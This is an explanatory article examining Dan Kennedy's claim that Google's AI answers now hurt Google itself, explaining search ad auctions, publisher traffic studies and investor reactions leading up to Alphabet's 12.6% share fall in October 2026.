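# "Google Zero comes for Google": Dan Kennedy's argument about AI search and the fall in Alphabet's shares, October 2026

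## How Google search makes money, and what "Google Zero" means

Shares in Alphabet, Google's owner, fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The evening before, Alphabet had reported that its search revenue for July to September grew 12%, and executives had said that AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, still earns less than ordinary search, according to Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026). The day after the fall, the media critic Dan Kennedy argued in *Google Zero comes for Google* (2026) that Google's AI answers were now hurting Google the same way they had hurt news publishers, by keeping people from clicking.

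### How a search turns into a charge

Google sells search advertising by the click, so a business can appear on the results page for free and pays only when somebody clicks its ad.

When someone searches for "waterproof hiking boots", Google holds an auction among the shops that have chosen to advertise on that search before it shows the results page. Each shop has already set a bid, the most it will pay for one click. Google explains on its help pages for advertisers that it runs a new auction for every search and a separate one for each location on the page, such as the top or further down.

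The highest bid does not necessarily win, because Google gives each ad a score, called Ad Rank, that also reflects the quality of the ad and of the page it links to. The score takes into account the likely effect of extras such as a phone number, and the context of the search, including the user's words, location and device, and the time. An ad must also reach a minimum score to appear at all. Google considers quality because it earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so an ad with a lower bid can be worth more if people are more likely to click it.

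The winner usually pays less than its bid, because it pays only enough to beat the advertiser immediately below. In Google's example, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the results. Only the first two qualify. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the advertiser with 50, which has no eligible rival below it, pays just enough to beat the minimum of 40. The ads with 30 and 10 appear below the results, where the minimum is 8, and the fifth ad does not appear.

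In a simplified example with invented numbers, Ad Rank is the bid multiplied by a quality score. Shop A bids $2 and has a quality score of 10, so its Ad Rank is 20. Shop B bids $3 and has a score of 5, so its Ad Rank is 15. Shop A gets the higher position and pays $1.51 for a click, because a bid of $1.50 would only have tied with shop B. Google's real formula includes more factors, but Google tells advertisers that a better ad can win a higher position at a lower price than a rival's.

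If the user clicks shop A's ad, Google charges the shop $1.51. If she scrolls past it or clicks an ordinary link to a magazine's boot reviews, Google charges nobody.

### Revenue as a product of three numbers

Over a quarter, those charges add up to:

**search revenue = queries × paid clicks per query × cost-per-click**

A query is one search. A paid click is a user's click on an ad, and cost-per-click is the average amount an advertiser pays for one. The equation is true by definition, because Alphabet defines cost-per-click as "click-driven revenues divided by our total number of paid clicks" in the quarterly report it filed on 28 October, quoted in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

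If 1,000 queries lead to 50 paid clicks at $2 each, Google earns $100, or 10 cents per query. If queries then rise to 1,200 but paid clicks fall from five per hundred queries to four, Google gets 48 clicks and earns $96. Searches have risen 20% and revenue has fallen 4%, unless advertisers pay more per click. A price of about $2.08 would bring revenue back to $100. We therefore can't tell from query growth alone whether revenue is rising; we also need to know the number of paid clicks per query and the price per click.

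Multiplying the last two terms gives revenue per query, which is low for a kind of search that "monetizes" poorly. Google does not publish this figure, but Alphabet reports the percentage changes in paid clicks and cost-per-click. Paid clicks are the product of the first two terms, so when they rise, an outsider cannot tell whether people searched more or clicked on more ads per search. Alphabet's count also includes clicks on ads outside search, in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

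### Ads on Google's pages and ads on everyone else's

Alphabet reports two kinds of advertising revenue separately, and the distinction matters for any claim that AI answers reduce Google's clicks. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines "Google Search & other" as revenue from Google's own search pages, plus ads in Gmail, Maps, Play and similar properties. This includes revenue from searches that reach Google because it is the default on a browser or phone. Alphabet pays browser providers, mobile carriers and manufacturers for that traffic.

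The other line is "Google Network", in which Google places ads on other companies' websites and apps through AdSense, AdMob and Google Ad Manager, and pays their owners part of the money. Alphabet tracks this business by impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than by clicks.

Google's search business earns nothing when a reader clicks an ordinary link to a newspaper article. If the newspaper uses Google's advertising services, Google keeps a share of the revenue from ads beside the article and pays the rest to the newspaper. The Network line is larger than Google's share because Alphabet generally counts what advertisers pay as revenue and lists its payments to partner sites as costs. When an AI answer satisfies the reader on the results page, the newspaper loses the whole visit. Google loses at most its share of the newspaper's ad revenue, and it keeps the reader in front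 of its own ads. Whether Google earns more overall depends on how often people who have read an AI answer still click on an ad next to it.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places above the links on an ordinary results page. Google adds one automatically when its systems determine that it would help. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* describes the typical case as a question with "no one right answer", or one where it helps to draw on several web pages.

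AI Overviews began in May 2023 as part of the Search Generative Experience, a trial that users had to opt into. Google tested the feature on some ordinary users in March 2024, according to MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches*. The general launch, first in the United States, came on 14 May 2024, when Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, announced it in *Generative AI in Search* (2024), subtitled "Let Google do the searching for you". Reid expected the feature to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, as Search Engine Land reported in *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

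AI Mode is a separate screen that works like a chatbot. The user asks a question, gets a generated text answer with some links to the web, and can ask follow-up questions. Google launched it in the United States at its I/O developer conference in May 2025, brought it to Britain in late July and expanded it globally that October. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, as Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

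Users can reach AI Mode through a shortcut under the search box, part of a redesign that 9to5Google described in *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* in May 2026, or by asking a follow-up question beneath an AI Overview. The trade site PPC Land noted after the same conference that Google had not made AI Mode the default, but that follow-up questions were bringing people into it from standard searches. In July, Pichai told investors in his remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had joined AI Mode and AI Overviews into "one seamless Search experience". By November, the search consultant Marie Haynes, in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming a single product. One session can now include both AI Mode and ordinary search, which makes it harder to compare what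 each earns.

At Google I/O in May 2026, Pichai said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion (*I/O 2026*). In July he again put AI Mode's audience above 1 billion. These figures count users, while the revenue equation uses searches, and they do not show what share of searches ends in an AI answer.

Google sells ads above and below AI Overviews through its existing ad auction, in all of the more than 200 markets that have the feature. Ads inside the summary are more limited. Google lists twelve countries for them, including the United States, India and Australia, in English only, and excludes sensitive subjects such as healthcare, finance, gambling and politics. These ads have to suit the text of the summary as well as the query. Google's example is a user who asks why her pool is green and how to clean it. She isn't really shopping, but the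 AI Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google can then show ads for pool vacuums.

Advertisers cannot choose whether their ads appear inside AI Overviews, and Google does not report separately on how ads perform there. Advertisers therefore cannot tell from their own accounts whether people click on these ads more or less than on traditional search ads. Google says people find the ads in AI Overviews helpful, citing internal data from 2024.

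Advertising in AI Mode is newer and still partly experimental. Google said in May 2025 that it was starting to test ads below and within AI Mode's answers, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop*. In January 2026 it began a pilot called Direct Offers, in which brands such as Gap and L'Oréal show deals to people shopping in AI Mode, PPC Land reported. Google announced two more formats in May 2026 in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search*. In the first, Google's Gemini model writes an ad to fit the question. Search Engine Roundtable gives Google's example, in which someone who wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest sees an ad highlighting the product features that match. The second format is for answers that list recommendations. Google labels both "Sponsored".

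### "Google Zero"

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge since 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Nilay Patel*, coined the phrase "Google Zero" in 2024. He used it to mean the point at which Google search sends websites almost no visitors. Carljoe Javier, in *Should we be worried about Google Zero?* (2026), recalls it as a warning about the day when Google would make AI its default in place of search. The phrase referred to an end point that website owners should plan for.

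Other writers soon used "Google Zero" for the decline in traffic itself. The Nation's August 2025 podcast episode *What Google Zero Means for Journalism* discussed how generative AI was already sending far less traffic to websites, especially news sites. A month later, OODA Loop's *Publishers race to counter ‘Google Zero’ threat as AI changes search engines* used the phrase for a sharp fall in traffic that media executives feared, rather than a complete loss. In June 2026, just after Google announced its redesigned search, Javier wrote that the day Patel had described had come, then corrected himself: "Or at least it's been announced."

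Kennedy has written Media Nation, a blog mainly about the future of local news, since 2005, and his four books include *The Return of the Moguls* (2018) and *What Works in Community News* (2024). He approaches the subject from the publishers' side, and he opens his post by admitting to "some grim satisfaction" at Google's bad day. He first uses "Google Zero" to mean the loss of search traffic that has hit small publishers hardest, then extends the phrase further to describe something that has happened to Google.

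In the second use, Kennedy carries over the idea that a person who reads the answer has no need to click. Taken literally, the term makes little sense here, since Google does not depend on visitors whom Google sends. When a person doesn't click through to a newspaper, the newspaper loses a visit and whatever the ads on the page would have earned. Google loses money only if the person would otherwise have clicked on an ad.

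## How AI answers reduced publishers' traffic, 2024 to 2026

Kennedy's comparison depends on AI answers having reduced publishers' traffic. There is good evidence that they did, but the size of the reduction is much less certain, because the largest figures count every visit lost from search, whatever the reason.

### 2024: Wikipedia and the news sites

Wikipedia's parent foundation publishes monthly counts of how many readers reach each article from a search engine. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the counts for December 2023 to December 2024. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. The study therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, then ran a similar comparison with French.

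The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of about 16%. Search traffic to the German versions fell by about 11%, although few of their readers could have been seeing AI Overviews. If the English articles had lost the same proportion, they would have averaged 3,764 visits a month. The actual figure is 5.45% lower, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute that gap to AI Overviews. Comparing only the English figures before and after May 2024 would have made the effect look nearly three times as large. A comparison with the French versions gives a gap of 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

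The 5% figure probably understates how much an AI Overview reduces traffic from a search that shows one, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches. But the figure would also include the effect of anything else that reduced traffic to English articles more than to German ones in those months, such as a change in how Google ranks pages.

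*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that news publishers' traffic declined after two events in 2024, the launch of AI Overviews in May and a "core update", a broad revision of Google's rankings, in August. Visits from search fell, but so did direct visits, from readers who don't go through a search engine, and a summary on a results page does not obviously explain the drop in direct visits.

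### 2025: fewer clicks and fewer visits

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Pew published the results that July, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) described the statistics a year later. The panel made 68,879 different searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one, though Pew counted anyone who left the browser for five seconds as having stopped.

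These percentages alone don't show that the overviews discourage people from clicking. Google tends to show one for long queries and for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a cup may not have wanted to visit a website anyway. After Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high with an overview present. They don't claim that the overviews caused the difference. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so some may have differed from what the panel saw in March.

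Traffic from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Chartbeat, whose software publishers use to track their readers, supplied the data to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The institute also surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who feared that search referrals would fall by another 43% over three years.

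Kennedy's figures come from a different breakdown of Chartbeat's data, which Sara Fischer reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (March 2026). They cover referrals from traditional search engines over the previous two years, so they start shortly before AI Overviews launched. Chartbeat drew the figures from thousands of client websites worldwide and sorted the sites by size.

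| Publisher size | Average daily page views | Change in search referrals over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

Kennedy concludes that local news outlets suffered especially badly. That is plausible, since many of them are small, but Chartbeat groups sites by page views, not by subject or place. Its data also cover sites that offer things like health advice and gardening tips.

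Axios reported other figures that Kennedy leaves out. Between December 2024 and December 2025, page views from Google Search fell 34%, close to the Reuters Institute's figure. Page views from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell 15%. AI answers above the search results can't directly explain the Discover decline, because nobody types questions into Discover. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals.

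Total traffic fell far less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers dropped 6% between 2024 and 2025. Axios calls that normal and says it could reflect an off year for elections and a shifting news cycle. News sites made up part of the search loss with readers who came directly or moved from one page to another on the same site. The 6% is an average, though, so a small site that relied on Google could have had a much larger drop.

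### 2026: an experiment

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested what people did when AI Overviews were taken away, which the studies above could not do. In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant installed a Chrome extension on a desktop computer and kept it for two weeks.

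The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. More than 95% of people in each of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked ordinary links 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews the extension had hidden. The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches with no click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved much alike on searches without an overview, where the extension had nothing to hide, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference.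 In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

Almost all the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Removing the overviews did not make people less satisfied with their searches.

Clicks on ads did not change either, averaging 0.02 per search in both groups when Google produced an overview. This counts against the second half of Kennedy's comparison, in which AI summaries reduce clicks on Google's ads. But ad clicks were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

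People in the AI Mode group clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary search. But many in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### How much of the decline AI Overviews explain

The 38% drop in clicks applies only to searches that show an AI Overview, which were 42 of every 100 in the experiment. Without overviews, 100 such searches would yield about 62 clicks to websites. With them, the total is about 52.5, because the 42 affected searches yield 16 clicks instead of nearly 26. Websites as a whole therefore lose about 16% of their clicks from Google, less than half of the 34% decline that Chartbeat measured.

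That comparison is rough. Chartbeat's figure covers publishers worldwide, and AI Overviews were already running in the United States when its 12-month period began. A site's loss also depends on what share of the searches leading to it show an overview. A site that relies on factual searches could lose the full 38%, or about 47% if the overview always came first on the page. Even 47% is less than the 60% that small publishers lost over two years. Unless overviews reduce clicks to small sites far more than to the average site, something else caused part of their loss.

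Chatbots are one possible explanation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found people used traditional search less and browsed smaller websites less after they started using chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of Google never sees a results page, so a study of clicks on Google's pages misses the lost visit, while Chartbeat's totals reflect it. The same is true of visits lost because people turned to social video or because there was less news that year. Chartbeat's data also reflects the visits a site loses when it drops in Google's rankings, whether or not an AI answer appears.

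### Google's reply

Google disputed reports that traffic had collapsed. Two weeks after Pew published its study, Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which the user does not quickly go back. She argued that people search more and see more links when they get AI answers, so fewer clicks per search need not mean fewer clicks overall. She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic as users moved towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts.

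Reid gave no figures for any of this. In response, the trade site Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Google does not disclose how many searches lead to a click and how many end on its own page. Publishers have been blunter. In July 2026, Axios' *The digital world disruption* described a "total collapse" of Google search traffic and said that Google had basically stopped sending people to websites, including Axios' own. The Chartbeat figure in the same article was a much smaller fall, 34% in a year.

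The experiment did not support two of Reid's claims. People who saw AI Overviews did not search more than people who didn't, although two weeks may have been too short for their habits to change. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference in the quality of their clicks, as measured by how long people stayed on the sites they reached and how often they left immediately.

Reid's point about traffic moving between sites is harder to dismiss. Google's total covers the whole web, including forums, shops and video sites, so it could hold steady while news sites lost a third of their search visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities had more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, which often cite Reddit. Google has the click counts that could show how much traffic has moved and how much has disappeared, but Reid's post did not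 include them.

### What publishers were doing in October 2026

By October 2026, publishers could keep their articles out of Google's AI answers, but many were reluctant to try. In June, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let them opt out without losing their place in the ordinary results (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Google made the opt-out available worldwide on 31 August.

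A single switch covers all the AI features, so a publisher cannot leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." Google had told publishers how often their work appeared in AI answers but not how many clicks resulted, and it had until 3 December to give British publishers the click figures. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, warned that news sites that opted out might also lose their place in the Top Stories carousel, which Google was putting inside AI Overviews.

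Opting out may not bring many readers back. Google can write its answer from other websites, and Agarwal and Sen argue that the answer keeps people from clicking even if a particular publisher opts out. A publisher that stays in gains little from being cited, since links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

Some publishers took payment instead. Katz (2026), in *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*, reported on 15 October that CNN had agreed a multiyear deal for Google's AI to make wider use of its journalism. The same day, Google announced that 400 publications had joined a separate programme, its News AI pilot (*400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, 2026). Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, had reported in July that publishers signing Google's new deals could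 not use the opt-out.

Publishers who sued Google in the United States were losing. Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in separate cases brought by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety. He noted that their claims rested on an "expectation", not an agreement with Google (Rao, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, 2 October 2026).

Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July, and by 11 August daily newspapers had complained to the country's competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). On 29 October, the day Alphabet's shares fell, five French groups representing magazines, specialist titles and other online businesses announced a complaint to the European Commission. The Commission had opened an investigation the previous December and can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue. The groups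 said that Google used their members' work to write answers likely to replace visits to their sites, but their public statement included no traffic figures, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

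## What investors thought AI would do to Google before October 2026

Alphabet's investors started worrying about AI more than a year before Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search. At first they mainly feared that people would take their questions to other companies' chatbots. That fear faded as search revenue kept growing, and by the spring of 2026 many investors thought AI answers were good for Google.

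### Fear of other companies' chatbots

Google introduced Bard, a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters pointed out the mistake, Alphabet's shares closed 7.68% lower at $99.37, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023).

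One wrong answer about astronomy can hardly alone explain Alphabet's $100 billion loss in market value. Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, that a company event had also failed to impress and that investors worried Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

The fear returned on 7 May 2025, when Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US antitrust case against Google. Cue said that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time in over two decades, and he blamed AI tools such as ChatGPT, according to Quartz. He added that Apple was considering AI search services for Safari. Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the browser's default search engine, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Shares Take $120 Billion Blow as Search Warnings Blare*, so investors had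 reason to fear that Google would lose that position as well as searches. Alphabet's shares fell 7.3% that day, the business site CTech reported.

Alphabet disputed that searches were declining. Cue's figure covered only one browser, so searches there could fall while Google's total rose, for instance if iPhone owners switched to Google's own app. Nine months later, Pichai announced that Apple would build its next AI models on Google's Gemini technology.

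### An early warning about Google's own AI

Some analysts had already suggested that Google might hurt itself. In June 2023, a month after Google began testing AI answers in search, the bank UBS and the research firm Bernstein both downgraded Alphabet's shares (Pastis, 2023, *Alphabet’s stock got downgraded twice in two days*).

UBS quoted an unnamed former Google advertising executive, who expected people to click on sponsored links in AI answers much less often than on ads in the old list of ten links. UBS thought Google could solve the problem with time, as it had when people moved from desktop computers to smartphones. In the meantime, it expected disruption to search advertising and lower profit margins, because Google was also spending more on AI.

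Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik was more worried about prices. He warned that Google's rush to put AI into its main search results could cause a "near-term air pocket on search ad pricing", a sudden drop in what advertisers pay. He complained that Alphabet had gone "from too slow to too fast in AI". Bank of America disagreed with both and kept its recommendation to buy the shares. Its analysts thought people might use chatbots in addition to ordinary search, in which case Google would gain activity without losing any.

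More than two years later, the predicted drop in prices had not happened. Alphabet's average cost-per-click and its paid clicks each rose 7% in the third quarter of 2025. Together, those increases come to about 14.5%, close to the 15% growth in search revenue. The prediction about clicks is harder to check without knowing how many searches people made.

### "Approximately the same rate"

By the summer of 2025 publishers were reporting large losses of traffic, and some investors wondered whether Google's revenue would suffer next, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. Alphabet's results that July reassured them. PPC Land (2025) reported Google's statement that AI Overviews had increased searches of the kinds that display them by over 10%. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said searches with an overview had "monetization at approximately the same rate" as traditional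 ones. AdExchanger called this answer "mantra-like" and concluded that publishers still had reason to worry but Google's shareholders could stop worrying for now.

Together, the two statements made a strong case for AI answers. If Google gets 10% more searches and earns the same amount from each, its revenue from them rises 10%. Revenue per search could fall by about 9% and the extra searches would still make up for it.

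Schindler repeated the claim on 29 October 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). He gave no figures, so investors had to trust him. Agarwal and Sen's experiment later offered some support, since people clicked on ads about equally often with and without overviews. But Schindler was describing an average, so Google could have been earning less on some searches, such as shopping searches, and more on others.

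Schindler also gave no such reassurance about AI Mode. When an analyst asked how the long questions people typed there affected advertising, he replied that Google was still testing ads in AI Mode and that it was "really too early to tell". About 75 million people a day were using AI Mode at the time. By July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users. Daily and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, but people were clearly doing much more of their searching in AI Mode by then.

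On the October call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked about talk on Wall Street that shopping through AI agents might earn less than ordinary search. The following February, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked how Google could increase its revenue from conversational searches when users relied more on the answer and less on the links. Schindler pointed to growth in searches and better matching of ads with long questions, but did not compare what AI searches and traditional ones earn (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026).

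On the same call, Pichai said Google had seen no evidence of "cannibalization", meaning that the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, was taking activity away from search. He was not addressing whether AI Mode was replacing ordinary searches within Google.

In July 2026, Schindler described monetization on searches with AI Overviews as encouraging, even as Google showed overviews on more commercial searches, according to PPC Land (2026). "Encouraging" is vaguer than the earlier phrase, "approximately the same rate", but the new wording does not show that the rate had fallen.

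### Growth and a record share price

Investors had good reason to believe Google, because its search revenue was growing faster.

| Quarter | Google Search and other revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| October to December 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| April to June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |

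Exchange rates account for some of the peak. They added about three percentage points to Alphabet's total revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026 and one point in the second. If search benefited equally, its underlying growth was about 16% in both quarters.

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Pichai said the number of searches was at an all-time high. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan noted that Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of searches and asked whether it could raise that share. Schindler thought it could, saying Gemini could work out what people wanted from long, complicated questions that Google had struggled to sell ads against. Investors could therefore hope for more searches and for ads on a larger share of them.

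Google had also cut the cost of its core AI responses in search by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, its model from late 2025. UBS's warning about margins had not come true either. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, kept 45.3% of its revenue as operating profit in the first quarter of 2026.

Alphabet's shares reached a record of $408.61 on 18 May 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), an AI training company. That was more than four times their closing price after the Bard mistake. Search was only one reason for investors' optimism. Pichai had told them in February that Gemini led several public rankings of AI models. Revenue from Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI tools to other companies, grew 63% in the first quarter.

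### Sharan's argument that Google was undercutting itself

Nine days after the record, Fortune published *How Sam Altman fooled Sundar Pichai*, a commentary by Sunil Sharan, a technology and energy strategist who used to run a smart-grid programme at General Electric. Sharan (2026) argued that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had frightened Google into damaging its own business. He wrote that Pichai was spending billions on AI summaries in search results that would "train the global public to stop clicking links" and so make Google's advertising obsolete.

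Sharan also thought Google could not easily return to its old form of search because investors would punish it, but that AI would put more and more pressure on its advertising if it continued as it was.

This is close to the argument Kennedy made five months later. Like Kennedy, Sharan gave no figures to show that people were also clicking on fewer ads, or on less valuable ones. He also didn't mention that Google's search revenue had just grown 19%.

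His claim that AI summaries teach people to stop clicking also conflicts with his description of AI as so unreliable that people have to do twice the work to check its answers. Checking an answer usually requires clicking through to other pages. The summaries can teach people to stop clicking only if people trust them or at least find them good enough.

Sharan could still have been right despite the revenue figures. He was predicting a change in people's habits, and Google had made AI Mode available worldwide only seven months earlier. Advertising income could keep rising while people slowly got used to clicking less.

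### The summer of 2026: researchers and spending

Alphabet's shares fell sharply several times in the summer of 2026, but the explanations people gave at the time had little to do with search. The first big fall came on 22 June, after two researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's early chatbot technology, was going to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic.

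The shares lost more than 5% that day and were briefly down almost 7%, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Stock Dips as Alphabet Loses Top AI Talents*. Quartz (2026) quoted an analyst, Luria, who said the departures raised concern that Google was "losing the war for talent". Quartz also pointed to an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI models as increasingly interchangeable. That was worrying for Alphabet, which had raised $141 billion since October to build AI infrastructure.

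Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that some Google models had also slipped out of the top five in public rankings. Although the article was critical, Kahn treated ChatGPT's threat to Google's search business as one the company had overcome. He suggested that Google might have become less bold because it felt safe. In *Alphabet*, the investment research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $433 and called the fall in their price a buying opportunity.

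Alphabet's shares fell as much as 5.4% on 5 August after reports that Jeff Dean, a chief architect of Google's AI strategy, was leaving to start a company with three other Google veterans, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026).

Between those two departures, the shares fell on 23 July, after Alphabet reported strong results the evening before. Its second-quarter revenue had grown 24%, to $119.8 billion. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported that this was 2.2% more than analysts expected and attributed the fall in the shares to the cost of AI. Alphabet had raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after that spending, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to minus $5.9 billion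 in the second.

Yahoo Finance put the loss in Alphabet's market value that day at about $275 billion, and Benzinga put it at $294 billion. Outlets multiply the fall in the share price by the number of shares, and they can reasonably choose different figures for each. They might use the closing price or the day's lowest price. Two of Alphabet's share classes trade at slightly different prices, and the company had issued new shares in June, so an older share count would be too low. With roughly 12 billion shares, a price difference of about $1.60 would explain the gap. Estimates of the loss after Cue's testimony had varied even more, from Bloomberg's $120 billion to Quartz's $155 billion.

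The spending made Alphabet's existing profits more important. In the second quarter, Google Services earned an operating profit of $39.5 billion, compared with about $8.8 billion for Google Cloud, so the business that includes search was still paying for much of the investment in AI. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, warned on the July call that search's next results would be compared with a stronger quarter, because its growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025. She also expected exchange rates to start reducing revenue growth slightly after several quarters of adding to it.

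## What Alphabet said about search on 28 October, and why AI Mode earns less

Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was nearly $7 billion, or 12%, more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected growth of about 15%, which would have brought in roughly $1.6 billion more than Google reported.

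Growth had already eased a little in the spring, so this was the second slowdown in a row, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Search revenue was $63.27 billion in the second quarter, according to Southern's *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026). It rose by less than $100 million in the third quarter, compared with more than $2 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

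On the call with analysts that evening, Pichai said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the past five years, and he credited Google's AI features. Abu-Fadel noted that he did not give the growth rate. According to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, Pichai said the growth included commercial searches. That matters because Google earns little from non-commercial searches, such as checking a date for history homework.

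### Schindler's explanation

Schindler told the analysts that search revenue had grown more slowly partly because AI Mode earns less. He also mentioned exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending, which NetEase describes as changes in some industries. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) notes that Google did not reveal how much less it earns from an AI Mode search. Schindler also did not say how much each of the three causes contributed to the slowdown.

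Some coverage left out two of these causes. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reprints a report from the technology site The Register, in which Schindler blames the slowdown only on "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". The same report gives search revenue as $63.25 billion, $100 million less than the figure in Alphabet's results. Abu-Fadel is more careful and says AI Mode was not the only reason growth was held to 12%.

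Schindler was optimistic about AI Mode. He said many of its queries are "upper funnel", meaning that they come early in deciding what to buy, and that Google could now reach those people sooner. He also said that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made most of these searches on Google.

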